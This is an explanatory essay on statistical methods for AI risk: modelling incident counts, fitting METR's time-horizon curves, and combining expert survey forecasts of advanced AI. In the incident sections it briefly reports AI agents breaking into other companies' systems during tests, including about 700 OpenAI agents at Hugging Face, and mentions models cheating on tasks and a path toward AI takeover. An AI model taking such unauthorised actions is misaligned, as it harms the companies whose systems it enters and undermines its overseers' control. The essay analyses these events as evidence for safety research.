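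Self-driving cars are one of the few cases with better data. California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days and declare the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the media reports in the AI Incident Database. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. Some of this weakness is expected, because even a random sample with so few collisions a month would follow the total only loosely. Still, an analyst could learn little about monthly collisions from the database.

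Abraham and colleagues also used the declared miles to calculate a rate per mile. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is better evidence against a large increase in danger than for an improvement.

Most AI systems have no declared measure of use comparable to miles driven, and incident reporting changes along with use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention brings in more reports as use grows, which creates a misleading correlation between reports and use. Later, as AI becomes routine, individual incidents may attract less coverage. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, which could mean safer use or more news about AI.

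A single editor's searches can also change the counts. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, and he warns that such concentrations don't measure how often harm occurred.

Analysts can try to estimate the share of incidents that are recorded and divide the count by it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) does this for security risks in language model software, using a classifier that sorts incident reports into 20 categories. It corrects each category's count for the classifier's precision (the share of its finds that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). In one part of the data, nobody had measured recall for 16 of the 20 categories, so the analysis assumes a beta distribution with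 a mean of about 1%. The middle 90% of that distribution runs from 0.05% to 2.9%, and dividing by a recall in that range multiplies the count by between 34 and about 2,000. The assumption about recall can therefore affect the estimate much more than the count does. The analysis includes this uncertainty in its results, and some categories could fall anywhere across ten or more places in the ranking.

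### Several incidents from one cause

In 2026, Meta and Google both reported that models had entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. If a fault in Irregular's set-up caused these events, they mostly show how often that set-up fails, and are not independent evidence of how often models break into other companies. Repairing the set-up would prevent all such events.

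Analysts also have to decide what to count. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. An analyst could record one intrusion or 700 misbehaving agents. Even if the correlation between agents was 0.5, the design effect from the previous section implies that the 700 would provide about as much information as two independent agents.

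Incident databases are inconsistent about what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database records an automated moderation system's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 Discord users as one incident, but records two scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs separately. The OECD monitor has one entry for four cases of South Korean students cheating with smart glasses. It also has an entry dated November 2026 about a break-in that an OpenAI agent carried out in June, because the Australian government had just responded to it.

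*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes the same difficulty in insuring AI subscriptions. One session with a coding agent can include hundreds of separate actions, and the contract doesn't specify which of them counts as an event.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That may be true of the total, but double counting also makes the counts more variable, so it can still mislead an analyst estimating the chance of an unusually bad year.

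### The negative binomial

The simplest way to allow for overdispersion is to let the rate itself vary. Suppose each year's rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape r, and the year's incidents are Poisson at that rate. The count then has a negative binomial distribution:

P(k incidents) = [Γ(k + r) / (k! Γ(r))] × (r/(r + μ))ʳ × (μ/(r + μ))ᵏ

The negative binomial distribution has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/r. A small r means that the rate varies a lot between years, and when r is very large the distribution is close to the Poisson. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) reports that the negative binomial fits road crash data better than the Poisson.

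The gamma distribution can also represent an analyst's uncertainty about a fixed rate, as in the updating example, but then the extra variance shrinks as data accumulate.

If incidents average four a year, a Poisson model has a variance of 4 and a negative binomial model with r = 2 has a variance of 12. Clustered incidents also have a variance of 12 if independent causes arrive at a rate of 4/3 a year and each produces exactly three incidents.

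| Incidents in a year | Poisson | Negative binomial | Clusters of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 11% | 26% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| 15 or more | 2 in 100,000 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 20 or more | 1 in 100 million | 0.2% | 0.05% |

A year with ten or more incidents comes about once in 123 years under the Poisson and once in 13 under the negative binomial. A response team staffed for nine incidents would therefore be overwhelmed about nine times as often under the negative binomial. Years without incidents are also more common under the negative binomial, so such a year is weaker evidence that a new safeguard works. Distributions with the same mean and variance can still have different tails, and the last two columns differ by a factor of about five for 20 or more incidents.

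### Incidents that trigger others

Sometimes one incident causes the next, as when a criminal copies a successful fraud. A Hawkes process describes this by raising the rate after every incident. In the common version that *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) gives, the extra rate fades exponentially:

rate at time t = λ + Σ c e^(−β(t − Tᵢ))

Here λ is the background rate, and the sum runs over the times Tᵢ of all earlier incidents. Each incident directly triggers c/β others on average, and those can trigger more. With c = 1 and β = 2, each incident directly triggers an average of half an incident. Each background incident then leads to an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two incidents in total, counting itself. Over long periods, the variance of the counts is four times the mean. To match the table's variance-to-mean ratio of three, each incident would have to directly trigger an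 average of 0.42 others.

A Hawkes process and a common cause can give similar yearly totals but require different responses. After a burst of copied frauds, the risk is highest in the next few days and then fades. If the incidents share a faulty test set-up, the risk stays high until somebody repairs it. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) warns that adding events up over long periods can hide self-excitation completely, so analysts need exact dates. For AI incidents, they need the dates of the events rather than the reports, because one widely reported case may send journalists looking for similar ones, which makes the reports cluster even if the harms do not.

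### Published fits to AI incidents

People who publish models of AI incidents rarely test their choice of distribution. Abraham and colleagues tested theirs for self-driving cars. Their monthly incident counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, and a negative binomial fitted barely better than a Poisson. The share of months with no incidents also seems consistent with a Poisson process. With 75 incidents in 128 months, we would expect 56% of months to have none, and the actual figure was 57%.

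However, the test is weak when the counts are this low. The negative binomial from the table, with r = 2, would have a variance of 0.81 at a mean of 0.62, close to the observed variance. At a mean of four, the same r would make the variance three times that of a Poisson. The self-driving data therefore don't justify using a Poisson for categories with more incidents.

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial from the start. With the dispersion set to 1.5, a month with three expected incidents has a variance of 16.5. They tried values from 0.5 to 2 and each time found that deepfake incidents moved to a persistently higher level in March 2022. This suggests that the date doesn't depend heavily on the dispersion setting, but it doesn't show that the negative binomial fits. Their measure of use is also rough because it relies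 on how many people had bookmarked popular deepfake software.

### What minor incidents reveal about unprecedented ones

If an event has never happened in T years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/T on its yearly rate, assuming a Poisson process. Four years without an AI disaster that killed a million people would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 a year. Even this weak bound assumes that today's systems are no more dangerous than those of four years ago.

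The long record of minor incidents doesn't give a better bound on the rate of disasters on that scale, because minor incidents have become more frequent as the record has grown. By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,618, and none was such a disaster. If every incident had the same independent chance of becoming one, the rule of three would put that chance below 0.19%. But the growth curve implies about 570 incidents in 2026, so the upper bound is still about one disaster a year. Clustering weakens the bound further, because the 1,618 incidents then represent fewer independent chances.

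Most of those incidents could not have become disasters. We can learn almost nothing about the risk of an AI system taking over its developer's computers from a lawyer's invented citations or a delivery robot's collision with a bus shelter. A fall in such incidents would not show that the larger risk had fallen. Estimating the chance of worse events from the severity of past ones requires further assumptions, which a later section examines for wars and epidemics.

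Minor incidents are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that hundreds of agents can take part in the same attack, so a safety plan is wrong if it multiplies their individual failure rates as if they were independent. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's view that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating on tasks seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a judgement about how the event happened and which steps remain, and counting incidents can neither confirm nor refute it.

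## Measuring how long a task AI can do: the choice of success curve

Incident records show harm that AI systems have already caused, but judging what they could do next also requires a measure of ability. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, the organisation that examined the Hugging Face intrusion. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

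The 12-hour figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The figure is the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's success rate crosses 50%, so it depends on the formula for the curve as well as on the model's results.

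### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR uses 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. If people were timed completing a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. Otherwise a researcher estimates the length. A model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

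METR then assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p = 0.8, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so with h = 12 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. With a shallower slope of β = 0.6, it is 1.2 hours.

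For each AI model, METR picks the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

A curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at long tasks it rarely solves. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers short tasks.

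### How a better record shortens the horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this fit. The old version subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The analysis that followed was a search for other choices with similar effects.

In one experiment, METR changed the data instead of the formula, counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

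This happens because the logistic has a thin tail at short task lengths. When a task's length t is much smaller than the model's horizon h, the predicted chance of failure is close to (t/h)^β. With β = 1, a model should fail a task a thousand times shorter than its horizon only about once in a thousand attempts. Real models sometimes fail very easy tasks more often than that.

Failures on short, easy tasks strongly affect the likelihood. Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on an easy task and a shallow curve predicts 90%. Each success favours the steep curve by a factor of 1.11, but each failure favours the shallow one by a factor of 100, so it takes about 44 successes to offset one failure. A few failures on short tasks can therefore make the entire fitted curve shallow.

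For Opus 4.6, the shallow and steep curves cross at about five hours, where both give a success rate of a little over 60%. Beyond that length the shallow curve is higher, so it reaches 50% later. Results on very long tasks could lower it, but none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR's experiment made no substantial difference for the weaker models, which have plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their 50% point.

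### Other curves and a test on held-out tasks

METR fitted eleven alternatives. The simplest keeps the logistic but gives all AI models the same slope. Another multiplies the logistic by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. METR loosely based that ceiling on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

Other alternatives replace the formula itself. The Cauchy curve comes from a distribution with extremely heavy tails:

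P(success) = 1/2 + arctan(β ln(h/t)) / π

Under this curve, failures on very short tasks are unsurprising. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long people live or machines last, and treats a model's failure at a task like a death:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. METR also tried non-parametric methods, which assume no formula for the curve. One, LOESS, fits short straight lines to neighbouring tasks, and another averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

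For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally changed less.

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to an AI model's remaining results, and predicted the results on the missing family. It scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because a similar task would often have remained in the data.

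The logistic with a common slope did best on both scores. METR had first tried moving each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving the further it moved them. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for every model apparently adds more noise than information. The ordinary logistic, the Weibull and LOESS were close behind, so the test gives little reason to prefer one of those shapes to another. It is also weak evidence about the ends of the curve, because a score averaged over all families depends mostly on ordinary tasks.

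Of the alternatives METR tried, the beta-binomial version of the curve deserves more work because, like the one for grouped test questions, it allows for correlated results. The standard fit treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, although a model that fails once will often fail again. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts at the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about 0.67, and eight attempts provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. METR set the correlation at only 0.1 in its beta-binomial version, and says it did not spend much time tuning any of the alternatives.

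### Errors in the task lengths

All these curves treat the length of each task as exact, even though two skilled people may need very different times for the same task and many lengths are estimates.

METR models each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by lognormal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale. About 80% of individual times fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. Averaging the logarithms of three people's times narrows this to a factor of about 1.8. For researchers' estimates of task length, which METR could check on tasks that people later completed, the standard deviation is 1.05 and the factor is 3.8.

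METR checked the lognormal with quantile plots, which it calls "passable", and saw no clear sign that the noise was larger for some tasks than for others. The check on estimates covers only tasks that somebody later finished. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so its estimate of the noise in the longest tasks is largely extrapolated from shorter ones.

Noise in the recorded task lengths widens the interval and also biases the estimate. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. A model that solves them therefore gets credit for longer tasks than it did. Noise also flattens the success curve, which lowers the 80% horizon.

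To estimate the size of this bias, METR used a method called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but anyone can add more. METR multiplied the lengths by extra lognormal noise, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then fitted the formula

horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(cd)

where d is the added variance as a multiple of the variance already there. Setting d = −1 gives an estimate for data without noise. For Opus 4.6 under the ordinary logistic, c is about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance would raise the 12-hour horizon to about 19 hours, and running the same formula backwards lowers it to 7.6.

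The correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. METR cannot rule out a true reduction of zero or one of 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

The correction brings the curves closer together. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizons in hours. The first column is calculated from the percentage changes in METR's results.

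| Curve | As fitted | After noise correction | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | about 11 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with common slope | about 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | about 11 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

Other ways of handling the human times raise the horizon. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a failure after five hours suggests that the task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The upward and downward corrections are of similar size, and no published estimate has yet combined them conclusively.

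### Which tasks are in the suite

The last column of the table shows how much the estimated horizon depends on a few tasks. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and an AI developer could in principle train on those. Excluding them lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under the ordinary logistic from 12 hours to about 7, before any correction for noise. This drop is larger than any caused by the alternative curves.

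Almost all of it comes from five machine learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where the previous model, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the 12 hours depends partly on how many of the long tasks are problems of this kind.

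METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The range was wider for Opus 4.6, for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so no result in the data tests it directly. All the estimates in the table lie inside the interval, though those in the last column are barely inside. METR computed the interval using the logistic curve and the recorded task lengths, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about either.

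The bootstrap behind the interval shows how the result could vary with another random draw of similar tasks, but real changes to the task set are less random. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to the current 228, mostly by adding tasks from the same source. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

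The measured time horizon varies far more with the kind of work. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even AI research inside AI companies is much harder than the benchmark tasks. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he gets a horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured, since an expert in familiar code can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Dividing by ten still leaves a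 factor of three or four, about twice the largest spread between METR's curves.

### What the curves imply at 99%

Some work needs reliability well above 80%. METR notes that people would automate certain tasks only if AI succeeded more than 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect. One example is an AI monitor meant to stop dangerous actions by other AI systems.

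Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, close to the logistic estimates for Opus 4.6. Any of the two-parameter curves can match both numbers exactly. For the logistic, β must satisfy (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.1, which gives 0.602. At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is

12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.602) = 12 hours × 0.00048 = 21 seconds

The same calculation for the other curves gives:

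| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 second |
| 99% | 21 seconds | 8 seconds | practically zero |

The Cauchy curve implies that the model fails about 5% of tasks that take a person one second, compared with 0.16% under the logistic. If the curve has a ceiling below 99%, the model never reaches 99% success, however short the task, so it has no 99% horizon. The common-slope logistic, which scored best on the held-out test, implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes for Opus 4.6.

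METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. This matches the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% after 300 independent tasks without a failure. METR's suite has only 66 tasks in its shortest group, and a perfect score on all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of 4.4%. Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

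METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the two trends are weaker evidence than they appear because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Even if the pace is the same, the starting point could be 21 seconds or far less. A developer who needs 99% reliability on a task therefore has to test that task directly, many times and in many variants.

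The low-success end of the curve matters for claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because an attacker who can easily retry may need only a 1% success rate. For the same model, the 1% horizon is about 25,000 hours (12 years of full-time work) under the logistic and about 560 hours under the Weibull. The data include no tasks longer than 30 hours, so they can't support either number, or a claim that the model's abilities stop somewhere in between.

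### Exponential growth or something faster

Most people use time horizons to follow progress, and for that purpose many of these errors cancel. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short. The data for testing this are not public.

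The shape of the trend is more contentious. METR fits an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which levels off, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but they don't show that no ceiling exists.

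Critics object that for models released since 2023, steady, accelerating and saturating trends fit the data about equally well but diverge afterwards. METR responds by pointing to the longer record, which goes back to 2019. But the trend steepens over that record. METR's own figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, whereas a single exponential would give about the same figure for each period.

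A worked example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same data points. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours today. On a steady trend, it doubles every four months. On an accelerating trend, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Fifteen months ago, the horizon would have been 55 minutes on the steady trend and about 90 minutes on the accelerating one. That gap is smaller than the usual factor-of-two error in a single model's horizon. Averaging over several models would remove only part of the error, because they are all tested on the same tasks. Two years from now, the horizon would be 768 hours (nearly five months of full-time work) on the steady trend and about 5,000 hours (two and a half years) on the accelerating one. The accelerating trend reaches infinity after 40 months.

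METR finds it plausible that growth will eventually outpace an exponential, since an AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon. According to METR, one influential forecast of automated programming moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on which growth curve is used. *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Both arguments rest on how AI systems develop, which is a better basis for choosing a growth curve than a slightly closer fit to a dozen data points.

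Measuring difficulty by the logarithm of human time may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily on this scale. He fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and his horizons predicted held-out results better. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's horizons passed through this range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may come from the tasks.

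By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the suite, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds continued exponential growth in some abilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

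Models did worse on tasks where success takes judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Such work has no agreed pass mark, so a horizon for it would depend on who does the grading as well as on the curve. The longer tasks should make estimates of the 50% horizon more precise, but estimating a 99% horizon would still require hundreds of short tasks.

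## Dates for advanced AI: fitting curves to expert forecasts

To get a date for advanced AI from time horizons, someone has to decide how long a horizon would be enough and how fast horizons will grow. Asking AI researchers for a date is more direct. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

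The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents answers a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what companies will adopt.

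### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give a probability for each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

Three points don't determine a full distribution, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This gives a cumulative curve for each person, F(t) = 1 − S(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. The paper then averaged these curves year by year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, used the same procedure.

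The gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale. Each answer gives one equation, F(t) = p, so two answers determine both parameters. The third answer lies on the curve only by chance.

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of advanced AI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The gamma distribution that matches the first two answers has a shape of about 4.5 and a scale of 4.8 years. It puts the chance within 100 years at 99.9996%, although the expert left a 10% chance of a longer wait. The gamma distribution that matches the last two answers gives a 35% chance within 10 years instead of 10%. Any other two-parameter family has the same problem, though the forecasts it fails to fit will come from different experts.

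When a curve can't match every point, the analyst needs a loss function, a rule for scoring the misses. AI Impacts minimised the squared error,

Σ (p − p̂)²

where p is the probability the respondent gave and p̂ is the one on the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and found that this rule often produces a curve that fits two answers well and ignores the third. The ignored answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted gamma gave 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were about 7,000 to 1, a ratio of 777.

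Squared error treats this as a small miss, no worse than fitting a 50% answer as 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

−Σ [p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

which penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not. Compared with a perfect fit, turning 50% into 60% raises the log loss by 0.02, while turning 90% into 99.98% raises it by 0.56, about 27 times as much. With the log loss, the extreme misfits disappeared. Adamczewski estimates informally that squared error had fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly, though most of its curves were close to those from the log loss.

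He also replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass smoothly through all three answers. A good reason to think that arrival dates follow a gamma might justify overriding some answers, but the surveys' authors gave none, and Adamczewski knows of none for any other family of distributions.

### Which choices moved the dates

Adamczewski tried to improve the fits to individual experts' forecasts with the log loss, his flexible curves, the Weibull and a generalised gamma, but none dramatically changed the combined forecast. He developed the flexible curves himself and offers them through a paid service, so he had little incentive to report that they made little difference. Most of the original gamma fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

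The method of combining the experts' forecasts matters much more. Suppose three experts put the chance of advanced AI arriving by 2060 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. If their figures for 2150 are 20%, 95% and 99%, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median likewise starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it gives a narrower distribution.

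Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities does not work, because a date has no upper limit. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues had recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, and it takes fewer than 1% of such answers to produce that mean.

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it is the same whether taken over years or over probabilities.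 He has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

The wording of the question has an equally large effect. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. In every survey, the 50% date for occupations has been at least 56 years later than the one for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the one about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

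Adamczewski's comparison shows how far the choices move the results:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116 rather than 2110 for occupations, which is a small difference compared with the others. The date of 2843 comes from averaging probabilities across people who disagree completely. If a fifth of respondents see no chance of full automation before 2800, the average can't exceed 80% before then, even if everyone else is certain. Adamczewski found one cluster of forecasts near zero and another near certainty for both 2080 and 2100.

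His last row weights the two questions equally because he regards them as two ways of asking the same thing. Using only one of them in a headline makes it easy to cherry-pick. Of the 20 works he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for either question, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks.

A combined date can still hide disagreement among experts. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of the individual curves put the probability by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average is narrow because it shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. Experts also disagree on narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve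 one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

### The dates as history

The four surveys used nearly the same questions. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives those for the fourth. AI Impacts collected the fourth survey's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

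| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were run before and after the release of ChatGPT. Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates, because a bias in the wording or method probably affects each survey similarly. Even so, the direction of change depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later.

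None of these dates is a current forecast, since even the latest answers are older than every model in the previous section except GPT-4. The fourth survey had a response rate of 10%, and its authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to select people for the survey.

### The 1% and 99% points

The choice of distribution family made little difference in Adamczewski's table partly because the table runs only from 20% to 80%, where the respondents' answers constrain every curve. Outside the range of the answers, the shape of each curve depends on the family's formula.

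In 2023, the median answers for all tasks among people who saw fixed probabilities were a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. Four two-parameter families of distributions can match both answers exactly. One of them, the log-logistic, is the S-shaped curve from METR's time horizons, flipped so that the probability rises with time.

| Years until the chance reaches | Weibull | Gamma | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
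|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
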